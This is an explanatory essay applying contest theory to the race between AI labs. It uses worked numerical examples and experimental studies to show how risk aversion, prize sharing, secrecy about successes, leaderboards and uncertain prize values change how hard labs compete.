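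The payment therefore encourages poor labs more than rich ones. If the labs started with more than about 68 instead of 20, any guaranteed payment out of the same pot would lower their effort. With a starting wealth of 100, each lab would spend 18.7 if the winner took the whole pot and 16.7 if the loser received 10.

In Liu and Treich's model, guaranteed payments always reduce the effort of labs that aren't prudent. Prudence alone isn't enough to make the payments raise effort, as the column for constant absolute risk aversion shows. But Liu and Treich prove that if a given increase in the payment raises the effort of one type of lab, it also raises the effort of any more prudent type, under a strict definition of "more prudent".

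### A prize that goes only to the runner-up

With three or more labs, a contest can reward second place without paying everyone who loses. In *Multi-prize contests with risk-averse players*, Fu, Wang and Wu (2021) study such contests among equal contestants, where each lower prize is awarded by a further lottery among the remaining contestants. They find that risk aversion affects the benefit of effort and prudence affects its cost, and they derive conditions under which one prize or several maximises total effort.

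Three equal labs with r = 0.02 and a pot of 100 illustrate both effects:

| Prizes for first, second and third place | Effort per lab, risk-neutral | Effort per lab, r = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 0, 0 | 22.2 | 13.5 |
| 70, 30, 0 | 17.2 | 16.1 |
| 70, 15, 15 | 12.2 | 9.5 |

Moving 30 from first place to second reduces the benefit of effort for a risk-neutral lab by more than a fifth. For the risk-averse labs, the benefit hardly changes, because the last 30 of a prize of 100 adds much less utility than the first 30. The cost of effort falls by 16%, because only one of the three labs now ends up with nothing, rather than two. Each lab therefore raises its effort from 13.5 to 16.1.

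If the two losers divide the same 30 equally, effort falls to 9.5. The losers are better insured than before, but a lab no longer gains by coming second instead of third. The winner receives 70 in both cases, so the size of the first prize alone isn't enough to tell whether the labs would race harder or more gently than for a single prize.

### A lasting market for runners-up

Risk-averse AI labs may speed up if several labs keep selling models for many years and none takes the whole market. Whether they do depends mainly on what a runner-up must do to earn its income.

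If customers divide their spending according to how good each lab's models are, the labs' race is close to a shared-prize contest. The swings in OpenAI's sales after its 2026 model launches seem to fit this description. A risk-averse lab that pays its own costs would race harder in such a market than if the winner took everything. The race therefore won't necessarily slow just because labs have less to fear from losing.

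Some of a runner-up's income doesn't depend on its effort, such as what Google earns from its stake in Anthropic. A government could also promise to support labs that fall behind, or the winner could share its profits with rivals under a windfall clause, a commitment to give away part of any enormous profit. Payments like these slow risk-neutral labs and labs with constant absolute risk aversion, but they could speed up a lab with little money that had been holding back for fear of ruin.

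The risk of speeding up poor labs is greater when the loser's payment is added to the prize money instead of taken from it. If a government adds 20 for the loser and leaves the winner's prize at 100, risk-neutral labs reduce their effort, but the labs with utility −1/wealth and a starting wealth of 20 raise theirs from 6.0 to about 10.1.

The effect of sharing also depends on who pays when a lab loses. When investors cover all the costs and break even on average, two sets of founders with r = 0.02 spend 30.2 each in a winner-take-all contest. In a shared-prize contest, they know what they will receive and what they must give the investors, so they spend 25 each. If equally cautious labs pay their own costs, sharing instead raises their effort from 19.0 to 25 each.

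A lasting market for runners-up might therefore encourage companies that fund themselves, such as Google and Meta, to try harder, while making founders who sold shares less desperate to come first. If managers at all of these companies are close to risk-neutral relative to the size of the prize, neither effect will be large.

### What experiments have found

Cason and colleagues compared a lottery for a single prize with a contest that shared the same prize in proportion to performance. The 144 subjects, all undergraduates at Purdue University, played 20 rounds of each contest against randomly chosen opponents, plus 20 rounds of a contest in which the best performer always won. The prize was 100 points, and an effort of e cost e²/100 points.

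The computer multiplied each subject's effort by a random number to determine performance. In half of the sessions, this number was between 0.5 and 1.5, and in the other half it was between 0 and 2. Risk-neutral subjects should put in the same effort in the lottery as in the shared-prize contest, but the actual averages differed:

| Random number | Risk-neutral equilibrium, both contests | Average effort, lottery | Average effort, shared prize |
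|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 34.6 | 51.3 | 45.2 |
| 0 to 2 | 31.1 | 46.1 | 42.4 |

Subjects put in 13% more effort in the lottery than in the shared-prize contest in the first set of sessions and 9% more in the second. Both differences were statistically significant and opposite in direction to Liu and Treich's result for people who are risk-averse and prudent.

Most subjects were risk-averse. Cason and colleagues gave them 15 choices between a sure dollar and a gamble for three dollars, and more than 60% chose the sure dollar more than eight times, when a risk-neutral person would have chosen it seven times. Risk-averse subjects put in about 5.7 units less effort than the others in the lottery and 3.2 less in the shared-prize contest. This fits the idea that attitudes to risk matter less when the prize is shared, but the estimates are too imprecise to establish that the two effects differ.

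A better explanation for the extra effort in the lottery may be that people enjoy winning. The subjects also played a contest for a prize of zero, and almost 60% of them spent money on it. Those who spent more on it also put more effort into the other contests. This tendency was strongest in the lottery, which has a clear winner, whereas both contestants receive something in a shared-prize contest.

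Even a modest pleasure in winning could cancel out the effect of mild risk aversion. Two labs with r = 0.01 spend 23.1 each for a single prize of 100 and 25 each if they share it. If winning the single prize also brings pleasure worth 10, they spend about 25 each in both contests. At r = 0.02, each lab would spend less than 25 on the single prize however much pleasure winning brought, so it would never spend more than it does for the shared prize.

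The prize of 100 points was worth only $2.50, so caution about money was unlikely to outweigh the wish to win. An AI lab could go bankrupt if it loses. But its founders may also enjoy winning much more than a student does, so the larger stakes don't guarantee that Liu and Treich's result would hold.

Most experiments comparing the two contests have found more effort in the lottery, according to Cason and colleagues. Unusually, their own subjects put in far more than the equilibrium effort even when sharing the prize. Cason and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Shupp and co-authors as one of several in which behaviour in shared-prize contests was close to equilibrium. Random shocks to performance may explain the difference, since the earlier shared-prize experiments didn't include them. Cason and colleagues also list the Shupp experiment among the work suggesting that proportional payments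 are sometimes the better choice.

*Essays on experimental investigation of lottery contests* reports an experiment that split the prize in other ways. One large contest with a single prize drew more effort than a contest with several prizes or two smaller contests. Unequal prizes drew more effort than equal ones. Risk-neutral theory predicts the same order, so the insurance from extra prizes doesn't seem to have been strong enough to change it.

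These comparisons could underestimate the effect of sharing the prize in a real race, because they don't show whether sharing attracts more competitors. In a 2010 experiment, Cason and colleagues let people decide whether to compete. Proportional prizes attracted more entrants and produced more total achievement than a single prize, because they discouraged weaker contestants less. A market that rewards every useful model might similarly keep smaller AI labs in the race, even if each leading lab put in slightly less effort.

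Graff Zivin and Lyons's *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance* (2021) tested prize structures outside the laboratory, in an innovation contest run with a large life sciences company. Participants were randomly assigned to compete for a single prize or for ten prizes that declined in size. According to the paper's slides, both groups had the same number of participants and the same total prize money, so the average reward was equal and only the risk differed.

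The single prize led to significantly more novel innovations than the ten prizes did, and it didn't reduce output on average. Among teams, it increased output. If the participants had been strongly risk-averse and prudent, we might have expected the ten prizes to draw more work from them. But output is only an indirect measure of effort, and people with a secure income may not have minded the risk of winning nothing.

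NBER's *The Size of the Prize Affected Technology Innovation Competition* (2020) attributes the more novel work to greater risk-taking under the single prize. Liu and Treich's model omits this response because its contestants choose only how much effort to make. If AI labs respond as the participants did, a winner-take-all race could lead them to try less familiar methods without spending more.

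## When labs cannot see each other's progress

In the contests described so far, each lab chose its effort once and then learned the result. A real race lasts for years, and a lab can speed up, slow down or quit as news comes in. Secrecy can stop a lab from learning whether the goal is feasible, whether a rival has already reached it, or how far ahead a rival is.

A lab that sees its rivals fail has reason to doubt that the goal is feasible. If it sees a rival succeed, it learns that the goal is feasible but may also have lost the prize. A lab that learns it is far behind has no new reason to doubt the goal's feasibility, but it may still quit or gamble.

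### A goal that may not be feasible

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a 10% improvement in the accuracy of its film recommendations, without knowing whether anyone could achieve it. *Contests for Experimentation* (Halac, Kartik and Liu, 2016) studies how the organiser of such a contest should divide a fixed prize, and what it should tell contestants about each other's successes, if its only aim is for somebody to reach the goal.

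In the model, nobody knows whether the goal is feasible. If it is, a lab has a constant chance of success at each moment it works. Work without success therefore makes every lab more pessimistic, and a rival's failure is as discouraging as a lab's own because both are attempting the same thing. The labs are risk-neutral and pay a constant cost while they work.

The organiser of a contest can announce every success immediately (a public contest) or announce nothing until the end (a hidden contest). The organiser can also give the whole prize to the first lab that succeeds or divide it equally among all the labs that succeed before a deadline. Under equal sharing, a lab that works hard but fails gets nothing, unlike in a shared-prize contest.

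Halac and colleagues prove that a public winner-take-all contest, which announces successes, does at least as well as any other public contest and any other winner-take-all contest. Sharing the prize lowers what a lab can earn by being first, and hiding successes makes labs competing for a single prize worry that somebody has already won it. But a contest that hides successes and shares the prize can do better than public winner-take-all.

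### An example with two labs

Suppose the goal has an even chance of being feasible. If it is, a lab that keeps working takes a year on average to succeed. The prize is 10, and work costs each lab 2 a year. Let f be the probability that a lab gives up before reaching a feasible goal. Both labs then fail with probability f², so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − f².

Under public winner-take-all, both labs fail with probability f² if the goal is feasible and for certain if it isn't. After both have failed, the chance that the goal is feasible is therefore f²/(1 + f²). Further work earns an average of 10 times this chance per year and costs 2 per year, so the labs give up when the chance falls to 0.2. At that point f² is 0.25, so they reach a feasible goal 75% of the time. This matches the paper's general rule that labs stop when the chance of feasibility equals the cost of effort divided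 by the product of the success rate and the prize, which is 2/10 here.

In a hidden winner-take-all contest, a lab that has failed does not know whether its rival has failed too. It can still win only if the goal is feasible and its rival has also failed, and the chance of both is f²/(1 + f). Setting this equal to 0.2 gives an f of about 0.56, so the labs reach a feasible goal about 69% of the time. Slides by Halac and colleagues (2015) on the same work give this condition for any number of labs.

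With hidden equal sharing, a lab that has failed puts the chance of feasibility at f/(1 + f). If it succeeds, it gets 10 when its rival fails and 5 when its rival also succeeds, so its average reward is 10f + 5(1 − f) = 5(1 + f). Multiplying the chance by the average reward gives 5f. The labs give up when 5f equals 2, so f is 0.4, and they reach a feasible goal 84% of the time. The paper's formula for hidden equal sharing reduces to the same condition.

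| Contest | Each lab gives up after | Chance of reaching a feasible goal | Average total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, winner-take-all | 0.69 years | 75% | 1.07 lab-years |
| Hidden, winner-take-all | 0.58 years | 69% | 1.02 lab-years |
| Hidden, equal sharing | 0.92 years | 84% | 1.52 lab-years |

The last column averages over feasible and infeasible goals, and counts one lab working for a year as one lab-year.

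### Why hiding and sharing work together

After 0.69 years without success, labs in the public winner-take-all contest give up. In a hidden contest, a lab at the same point doesn't know whether its rival has succeeded, and there is a one in six chance that it has. If so, the goal is certainly feasible, and with equal sharing, more work brings in 5 a year. If the rival has failed too, more work brings in 2 a year, as in the public contest. The average is 2.5, which is more than the cost of 2, so the lab continues. If the first lab to succeed took the whole prize, more work would bring in nothing when the rival had already succeeded. The average would then be about 1.7, and the lab would already have quit.

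In this example, hidden sharing makes the labs persist for longer but doesn't bring the first success forward. Both labs work at full effort for the first 0.69 years, as they would in the public winner-take-all contest. Some of the extra work after that duplicates what a rival has already done. If the goal is feasible, both labs reach it 36% of the time. Average total effort is 42% higher than under public winner-take-all, but the overall chance of a success, including cases where the goal is infeasible, rises only from 37.5% to 42%.

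If the goal were a dangerous capability, an outsider might prefer labs to give up early. Sharing the prize and making successes public would encourage this. With no deadline, a lab that saw its rival succeed would keep trying until it succeeded too, since half the prize brings in 5 a year at a cost of 2. The first lab to succeed could then expect to earn only 5, so neither lab would start or continue once the chance that the goal was feasible fell below 40%. They would reach a feasible goal at most a third of the time, but if one lab succeeded, the other would too.

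With two labs, Halac and colleagues find that hidden sharing beats public winner-take-all if a lab would continue for half the prize after learning that its rival had succeeded. If the prize in the example were only 3 and the goal had an 80% chance of being feasible, half the prize would bring in 1.5 a year, less than the cost of 2, so the lab would stop. In that case, public winner-take-all would reach a feasible goal 50% of the time, and hidden sharing 41%.

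The advantage of hiding successes also depends on labs learning from each other. Public winner-take-all would be best if everyone knew that the goal was feasible, or if the labs used such different methods that they learned nothing from each other's failures. Labs that train similar models on more and more computing power probably do learn from each other's failures, but a lab with an unusual approach might learn little.

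Adding labs also has different effects under the two schemes. Under public winner-take-all, more labs reach a feasible goal sooner but no more often, because they also become discouraged sooner. Under hidden sharing, the chance of success in the example rises from 75% with one lab to 84% with two and about 88% with five. Adding labs can also lower the chance. In an example that Halac and colleagues plot, it peaks at three labs, because each lab expects a smaller share of the prize when more rivals succeed.

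When there are many labs, an intermediate rule can do better than hiding everything. The organiser stays silent until a certain number of labs have succeeded, then announces that they have. This number should be the largest at which an equal share of the prize still covers a lab's cost of working, which is five in the example. Halac and colleagues prove that combining this rule with equal sharing gives the best contest among those that never pay a later success more than an earlier one. Their proof covers only announcements that reach every lab alike and don't depend on chance.

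### Keeping a success quiet

No organiser decides what AI labs tell each other, so it matters whether a successful lab would choose to stay silent. If it announces its success, rivals learn that the goal is feasible, but also that they will have to share the prize. In the two-lab example, the successful lab does better to stay silent, because the news would encourage its rival more than discourage it. A rival that was about to give up would instead work until it succeeded, and the first lab would lose half the prize.

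If the prize were smaller, an announcement could make the rival drop out. A lab would also have to prove its claim, which Halac and colleagues note may be difficult without revealing the innovation. Labs are therefore most likely to keep successes secret when the market is large enough to support several of them.

Patent law is a rough comparison. Until 2013, the United States granted patents to the first person to invent, rather than the first to file. Inventors could delay filing, and rivals with competing claims often settled by licensing patents to each other. Halac and colleagues compare the old rule to a hidden contest with a shared prize, and the current first-to-file rule to a public winner-take-all contest. They suggest that the old rule may have produced more innovation when inventors were unsure what was feasible, because it limited disclosure.

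An organiser who wants to maximise total effort, rather than obtain one success, would choose a different design. Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo (2026), in *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests*, find that the best design for risk-neutral contestants withholds feedback in an early phase, then reveals each success immediately. The prize goes to one winner, chosen by a kind of raffle in which an early success earns more tickets than a late one. During the early phase, contestants keep working even after they have succeeded, because they don't know that they have. This phase is hard to apply to AI, since a lab can usually test its own model.

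### What risk aversion would add

Halac and colleagues assume risk-neutral labs, so their proofs don't show what cautious ones would do. The same reasoning about when to stop still works with constant absolute risk aversion, because wealth then doesn't affect a lab's choices. At the point of giving up, a prize V is worth only as much to the lab as

(1 − exp(−rV)) / r

when compared with the small sums it spends on further work. Suppose that r is 0.1 in the two-lab example, so each lab would value a coin toss for 10 or nothing at about 3.8. A prize of 10 then counts as 6.3, and a prize of 5 as 3.9.

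With these values, the labs reach a feasible goal 54% of the time under public winner-take-all, 45% under hidden winner-take-all and 64% under hidden sharing. Caution makes them give up sooner in all three contests, but it does the least harm under hidden sharing. Half the prize is now worth 62% as much to a lab as the whole prize, so a successful lab loses less by sharing.

Each month of failure makes a self-funded lab poorer. If the lab becomes more risk-averse as it loses money, it will give up even earlier. Founders who have sold shares to pay for the search don't face the same pressure, as long as investors keep funding it.

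### A laboratory test

*Experimenting with Contests for Experimentation* (Deck and Kimbrough, 2017) tested a version of the model with two players and two periods. The 56 subjects, mostly students at the University of Alaska Anchorage, could draw a poker chip from a bag or take $6 instead. A green chip counted as a success, worth up to $40. The bag had a 20% chance of holding only black chips. Otherwise, the chance of drawing green was 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, depending on the task.

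Each subject faced all four combinations of public or hidden results and single or shared prizes. In each, they stated in advance whether they would draw again after a black chip. One randomly chosen task determined their pay. The interesting choices are those where a first failure leaves real doubt. The table gives the average winnings from a second draw, assuming the rival would also draw again. In the public contest, the subject knows the rival has failed too.

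| Chance of green in a feasible bag | Public, winner-take-all | Hidden, winner-take-all | Hidden, shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $6.06 | $4.92 | $5.86 |
| 50% | $7.50 | $5.00 | $8.33 |
| 75% | $3.75 | $2.34 | $7.97 |

A risk-neutral subject should draw again if the figure is above $6. When the chance of green is 75%, two failures are strong evidence of a bad bag, so subjects should quit in the public contest. In the hidden shared contest, subjects should continue because the rival may well have drawn green.

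Subjects behaved roughly as the theory predicts. At 75%, they drew again about 60 percentage points more often in the hidden shared contest than in the public winner-take-all contest. At 50%, the difference was small and not statistically significant, as predicted. At 25%, the theory favours the public contest, but subjects behaved almost identically in both.

The result at 25% is weak evidence against the theory, because the predictions depend on differences of a few cents. They also assume the rival draws again. If the rival quits instead, a second draw in the hidden shared contest is worth $6.56, so drawing again may have been sensible.

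Behaviour in the hidden winner-take-all contest is harder to reconcile with the theory. At 75%, a second draw in this contest was worth less than $6 whatever the rival did, yet subjects drew again 43 percentage points more often than in the public winner-take-all contest. They may not have thought enough about the possibility that the rival had already won. Deck and Kimbrough conclude that hiding results encouraged further attempts under either prize rule, and that combining hidden results with a shared prize encouraged them most. If AI labs make the same mistake, secrecy could prolong even a winner-take-all race.

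Some subjects may simply have liked drawing chips. When the chance of green was only 5%, 66% still entered the contests, although a first draw was worth at most $1.60. Most subjects were close to risk-neutral or slightly risk-averse. Subjects who had accepted more gambles when playing alone were more likely to try again after a failure.

### Falling visibly behind

When labs know that the goal is feasible and that nobody has reached it, they may still watch the gap between them. Suppose two risk-neutral labs race through up to three stages, each of them a lottery contest, and the first to win two stages takes a prize of 100. Working backwards from the last stage gives these efforts:

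| Stages won so far | Effort in the next stage | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.4 each | 32.8 |
| One lab has won one | Leader 14.1, laggard 4.7 | 18.8 |
| One each | 25 each | 50 |

The laggard cuts its effort sharply because winning the next stage would only bring it level, with another stage of high effort still to come. The leader can then reduce its own effort slightly, from 16.4 to 14.1, and still have a 75% chance of winning the race in the next stage. If the laggard does catch up, both labs put in more effort than they did at the start.

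Total effort averages 64 when the labs can see who has won each stage. If they learned nothing until all three stages were over, each would exert 12.5 units of effort on every stage, for a combined total of 75. Neither lab would know that it was behind or that the race was already decided.

Older models of patent races differ on how much a small lead matters. *Hail Mary Pass* (Liu, 2023) cites 1983 work by Drew Fudenberg and co-authors as an example of research in which a slight advantage makes the rival drop out at once. In other models, including one Christopher Harris and John Vickers published in 1987, the laggard tends to fall further behind. The leader also tends to pull further ahead in the three-stage example, even though it spends less than before, because the laggard cuts its effort by much more.

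### When a laggard gambles

A lab that is behind can take a bigger risk instead of quitting, much as an American football team that is about to lose may throw a long, desperate "Hail Mary" pass. In Liu's model, each of two labs can use a safe method, which makes steady progress, or a risky one, which may make much more progress or much less. Both labs can always see the gap between them. In the basic version, only the lab in front can achieve the final success, and a lab that drops out cannot return.

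Liu finds that a laggard always chooses the risky method as long as it stays in the race, no matter how poor that method is on average. If it played safe, the leader could play safe too, and the gap would never close. The laggard would then be spending effort with no chance of winning, so it would do better to quit. In Liu's model, a lab's position in the race determines whether it takes risks, whereas in Kim and colleagues' contest, equal labs took risks to compete for unequal prizes.

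The laggard quits if the gap grows too wide. A larger prize or a lower cost of effort keeps it in the race at wider gaps. If the risky method's results barely vary, even a tiny lead drives the laggard out, as in the 1983 model.

The leader normally uses the safe method when the risky one is no better on average. If the risky method is somewhat better, the leader also uses it when the laggard is close to quitting, because a lucky advance would end the competition. If it is much better, both labs always use it. Suppose the leader would succeed in a year on average, the prize is worth five years of costs, and the labs hardly discount the future. If the risky method's progress over a year has a standard deviation equal to a year of safe progress, the leader always prefers it only if it is at least 46% faster on average.

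A smaller gap between the winner's and loser's prizes can keep the laggard racing. In an extended version of the model, the laggard can also succeed, at a lower rate, and the loser may receive a prize. Suppose the leader succeeds at a rate of 1 a year, the laggard at 0.1, and effort costs each lab 2 a year. With total prize money of 3, giving everything to the winner keeps the laggard in the race longest. With 10, an almost equal split is best, and it keeps both labs in the race until one succeeds. In this example, that would shorten the average wait only slightly, from a year to about eleven months.

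A lab has to know it is behind to recognize that it should gamble. If it cannot see the gap, it might choose the safe method when it is behind, or take a gamble when it is ahead and lose its lead.

### Evidence from public leaderboards

In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) studied what contestants do when they can see each other's scores. They used data from 57 contests on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to make the most accurate predictions from a dataset. The prizes averaged about $30,000, and a typical contest attracted hundreds of teams. Each contest had a public leaderboard that showed the score of every submission as it arrived.

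Lemus and Marshall estimated how much effort each submission took and how much teams' scores varied. They then calculated what the same teams would have done without the leaderboard, seeing only their own scores. On average, the leaderboard raised the number of submissions by 21% and the best score by 1.7%. Most of the extra submissions came from stronger teams, which could see that they needed to do more to win. Weaker teams seem to have submitted less, though this effect was not statistically significant.

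They also ran 44 small student contests and randomly chose half to have a leaderboard. Each contest had five invited contestants and a $50 gift card for the winner. Contests with a leaderboard received about 39 submissions on average, compared with about 8 without one, and their best scores were higher. The difference probably exaggerates the effect of seeing rivals' progress, because students without a leaderboard received no feedback even on their own submissions, whereas an AI lab that cannot see its rivals can still test its own models.

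Discouragement mattered in some contests. Lemus and Marshall's model predicts that the leaderboard lowered the best score in about a fifth of the Kaggle contests. The leaderboard increased submissions most where each submission took a lot of work relative to the prize, and where the stronger teams' scores varied a lot. This variation made the lead change more often, so teams that were behind had more reason to continue.

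Secrecy therefore had opposite effects in the studies. Hidden results kept Deck and Kimbrough's subjects trying because seeing a rival fail would have made them doubt that success was possible. On Kaggle, nobody doubted that a better prediction was possible, and teams mainly used scores to judge how much more work they needed to do. Openness may speed up AI labs if they are mainly unsure how much work success will take, but slow them down if they are mainly unsure whether it is possible.

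### What AI labs can see of one another

Public tests of released AI models resemble a leaderboard. New frontier models are expensive, and the lead changes often. Lemus and Marshall found that a leaderboard encouraged the most effort under these conditions. Publishing scores probably makes the leading labs work harder, although it may cause weaker ones to stop.

AI labs have more control over what their rivals see than Kaggle teams do. Kaggle posts each score as soon as a team submits, while a lab can keep a finished model to itself. Even on Kaggle, the team at the top of the public leaderboard won only about half the time, because the final ranking used different data. Public tests are a still weaker guide to a lab's position when the lab hasn't entered its best model.

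After Anthropic's promise in November 2026 not to rush its models, for example, a rival that hears nothing from the company for several months cannot tell whether a training run has failed or a powerful model is in safety testing. Once Anthropic releases the model, rivals learn that its abilities are achievable and roughly how far behind they are.

Labs announce new models but have little reason to publicise failed training runs, so their rivals hear about many successes, after a delay, and few failures. In Halac and colleagues' model, this would help keep labs optimistic about a goal that might not be feasible. If the labs also expect to share the market, the race comes close to the hidden contest with equal sharing, in which labs persist longest. When a lab holds back a finished model for safety tests, its rivals may then spend those months working towards something it has already built.

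## When nobody knows what the prize is worth

In the models so far, the labs have known the value of the prize, even when they doubted that anyone could reach it. A real lab could build AGI first and then earn much less than it expected, because rivals copied it quickly or a government capped its prices. This risk is separate from the risk of losing. If a prize will turn out to be worth either 50 or 150, even a lab that is certain to win doesn't know which it will get.

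When the prize's value is certain, more effort makes a favourite's position safer. But suppose the prize is equally likely to be worth 20 or 180. A favourite that raises its chance of winning from 60% to 70% then increases the variance of its winnings from 6,240 to 6,580, because it is more likely to end up with a prize of uncertain value. With this prize, more effort makes a lab's position safer only if its chance of winning is already above 82%.

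### Why risk-neutral labs respond only to the average

If a lab's chance of winning is the same whatever the prize turns out to be worth, its average winnings are that chance times the average prize. A risk-neutral lab cares only about this average. Einy, Haimanko and colleagues (2014), in *Tullock Contests with Asymmetric Information*, confirm that in a lottery contest, two risk-neutral labs with the same information each spend a quarter of the prize's average value.

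If neither lab knows whether the prize is worth 20 or 180, each spends 25, the same as it would for a prize known to be worth 100. If both learn the value before choosing their effort, each spends 5 when the prize is worth 20 and 45 when it is worth 180, which again averages 25.

### How an uncertain prize discourages cautious labs

Treich's *Risk-aversion and prudence in rent-seeking games* implies that equal labs that are both risk-averse and prudent spend less competing for a risky prize than for a certain one with the same average value. Liu and Treich explain that this happens because risk aversion lowers the benefit of effort and prudence raises its cost.

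Suppose two labs with constant absolute risk aversion of r = 0.02 compete in a winner-take-all lottery contest, and the loser's marginal utility is 1. If the prize is a certain 100, the winner's marginal utility is 0.135. If the prize is equally likely to be 50 or 150, the winner's marginal utility is 0.368 or 0.050, which averages 0.209. Compared with the certain prize, a unit of money spent on effort hurts the winner much more if the prize is 50 and only slightly less if it is 150, so the expected cost of effort rises by 6.5%. The expected benefit of winning falls by 8.5%, because the chance of an extra 50 doesn't make up for the chance of 50 less. Each lab's effort therefore falls from 19.0 to 16.4.

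In general, each of the two labs spends

x = (1 − M) / [2r(1 + M)]

where M is the average of exp(−rV) over the possible values of the prize. A risky prize therefore has the same effect as the certain sum that the labs would accept in its place. For a prize of 50 or 150, this sum is about 78.

Menegatti finds that uncertainty about the prize reduces the effort of risk-averse labs, even without prudence, when they pay for that effort in an earlier period. The cost then doesn't depend on how the prize turns out, so uncertainty only lowers the benefit. With r = 0.02 and the same wealth in both periods, each of two labs spends 9.0 competing for a prize known to be worth 100, 8.4 if it could be worth 50 or 150, and 7.1 if it could be worth 20 or 180.

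Uncertainty about a lab's other income has the opposite effect in Menegatti's model if the lab is prudent. If the prize is known to be worth 100 but each lab's later income from other sources could be 50 higher or lower, each lab spends 12.9 instead of 9.0, because winning would cushion a bad year. A company that is unsure how its older businesses will do might therefore compete harder in AI, as long as the AI prize is reasonably safe.

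### When labs share an uncertain prize

In *Risky Rents*, Guigou, Lovat and Treich (2016) study equal competitors who divide a prize of unknown value. Their examples include companies lobbying for free pollution permits whose future price is unknown. Each company can work out its share of the permits from everyone's efforts, but not what that share will be worth.

For two labs that divide the prize in proportion to effort, the paper's condition becomes

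x = ¼ × [average of V + covariance of V and u′ / average of u′]

Here u′ is a lab's marginal utility after it has received its share and paid for its effort. Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. For a risk-averse lab, the covariance between the prize's value and u′ is negative, because a more valuable prize makes the lab richer and so reduces the utility it gets from another unit of money. Guigou and colleagues interpret the covariance term as a risk premium, like the discount that investors demand on a risky stock.

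With r = 0.02 and a prize of 20 or 180, another unit of money is about five times as useful to a lab when the prize turns out to be 20 as when it turns out to be 180. The lab therefore weights the small prize at 83% and the large one at 17%, for a weighted average of 46.9. The covariance term is the difference between 46.9 and the plain average of 100. Each lab spends a quarter of 46.9, or 11.7.

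The weighted average is below the plain one for any risk-averse lab, prudent or not. Risk aversion alone therefore keeps effort below what the same labs would spend on a prize known to be worth the same average amount. Guigou and colleagues also prove that effort falls further as the labs' shared risk aversion increases. At r = 0.01, each lab would spend 17.4 on a prize worth either 20 or 180.

These results apply only to contests where the competitors are equal and each additional unit of effort improves a lab's position less than the one before. Guigou and colleagues say that if the returns to effort increase instead, a riskier prize can raise effort under special conditions. This could matter in AI if a small training run achieves almost nothing and a large one achieves a lot.

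### How uncertainty can reverse the effect of sharing

When the prize is certain, sharing it makes risk-averse, prudent labs spend more than they would for a single prize. The two formulas above show that this can change when the value is uncertain. For two labs with r = 0.02 and an average prize of 100, each lab's effort is:

| Value of the prize, equal chances | Winner takes all | Shared in proportion to effort |
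|---|---|---|
| 100 for certain | 19.0 | 25 |
| 50 or 150 | 16.4 | 19.2 |
| 20 or 180 | 12.1 | 11.7 |
| 0 or 200 | 8.1 | 6.0 |

Sharing the prize draws more effort than a single winner does until the possible values are about 23 and 177, and less effort after that. When labs are less cautious, the reversal takes more uncertainty. At r = 0.01, it happens at about 9 and 191. These results are calculated from the two formulas and are not a published theorem. Other utility functions could move the crossing point or remove it.

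The reversal occurs because sharing insures labs against losing but not against a small prize. If two labs equally share a prize of 20 or 180 and spend 25 each, both lose 15 whenever the prize is small. In a winner-take-all contest, the loser gets nothing whatever the prize is worth, so only the winner's payoff depends on its value.

In the winner-take-all contest, the fear of losing has also already reduced effort, and spending levels off as the prize grows. A prize of 20 or 180 has the same effect there as a certain prize of 52.7, but effort is only 37% lower than with a certain prize of 100. In the shared contest, effort is proportional to the equivalent certain prize, which is 46.9, so effort is 53% lower.

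These figures assume that the labs choose their effort before they learn the prize's value. If both labs first learned whether the prize was 20 or 180, average effort would rise from 12.1 to 14.3 with a single winner and from 11.7 to 25 with a shared prize. Better public information can therefore speed up a race among cautious labs even when it doesn't raise the prize's expected value. A government could have this effect by announcing clear rules for selling advanced AI, even if the rules were no more generous than the labs had expected.

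### Why still more risk can raise effort

Risk-averse labs always put less effort into competing for a shared prize of uncertain value than for one whose known value equals the uncertain prize's average. That doesn't mean every increase in uncertainty lowers effort further.

Suppose a shared prize has an 80% chance of being worth 25 and a 20% chance of being worth 400. Two labs with r = 0.02 spend 6.8 each. Now suppose the jackpot, instead of being 400, is equally likely to be 250 or 550. The average prize is still 100 and the risk is greater, but each lab's spending rises to 7.1.

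A lab that already expects half of a jackpot of 400 has little use for a larger share. If the jackpot might turn out to be only 250, extra money would be about 4.5 times as useful to the lab in that outcome, so it has more reason to compete for a larger share. Guigou and colleagues call this the prudence effect. It works against the ordinary effect of risk aversion and is slightly stronger here.

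They show that relative prudence determines whether this can happen. Relative prudence is −w × u‴(w)/u″(w), where w is the lab's final wealth and u″ and u‴ are the second and third derivatives of its utility function. It measures how quickly the marginal utility curve flattens as the lab grows richer. At a relative prudence of 2, a 1% rise in wealth makes the curve about 2% flatter. If a prudent lab's relative prudence never exceeds 2, more risk never raises its effort.

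The number 2 comes from the benefit of effort, which is roughly proportional to w × u′(w). A more valuable prize makes each extra share of it larger, but also makes each extra dollar less useful. The second derivative of this benefit is 2u″(w) + w × u‴(w). When it is negative, the benefit is concave in wealth, so spreading out the possible values around the same mean lowers the average benefit. For a risk-averse lab, the second derivative is negative exactly when relative prudence is below 2.

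Relative prudence is 1.5 if utility is the square root of wealth, 2 if it is the logarithm, and 3 if it is −1/wealth. With constant absolute risk aversion r, relative prudence is r times wealth. At r = 0.02, it reaches 2 only when final wealth is 100. This is why every increase in risk in the table lowered effort, but spreading out the jackpot raised it.

### When one lab knows more than the other

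One lab may know more than another about the prize's value, for example because it has tested an unreleased model with customers. *Information in conflicts* (Wärneryd, 2003) studies a contest between a player who knows the prize's value and one who knows only how likely each value is. In a lottery contest, the two spend less than they would if both knew the value or if neither did.

Einy and colleagues give exact formulas for risk-neutral players. If the prize is equally likely to be 20 or 180 and only one of two labs knows which, the results are:

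| | Prize is 20 | Prize is 180 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed lab spends | 0 | 40 | 20 |
| Uninformed lab spends | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Uninformed lab's chance of winning | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| Informed lab's profit | 0 | 80 | 40 |
| Uninformed lab's profit | 0 | 40 | 20 |

The uninformed lab wins twice as often as its rival but earns half as much. It always wins the small prize, because the informed lab doesn't compete for it, so the prizes it wins are worth only 60 on average. The uninformed lab therefore has a reason to put in less effort, and total effort falls from 50 to 40.

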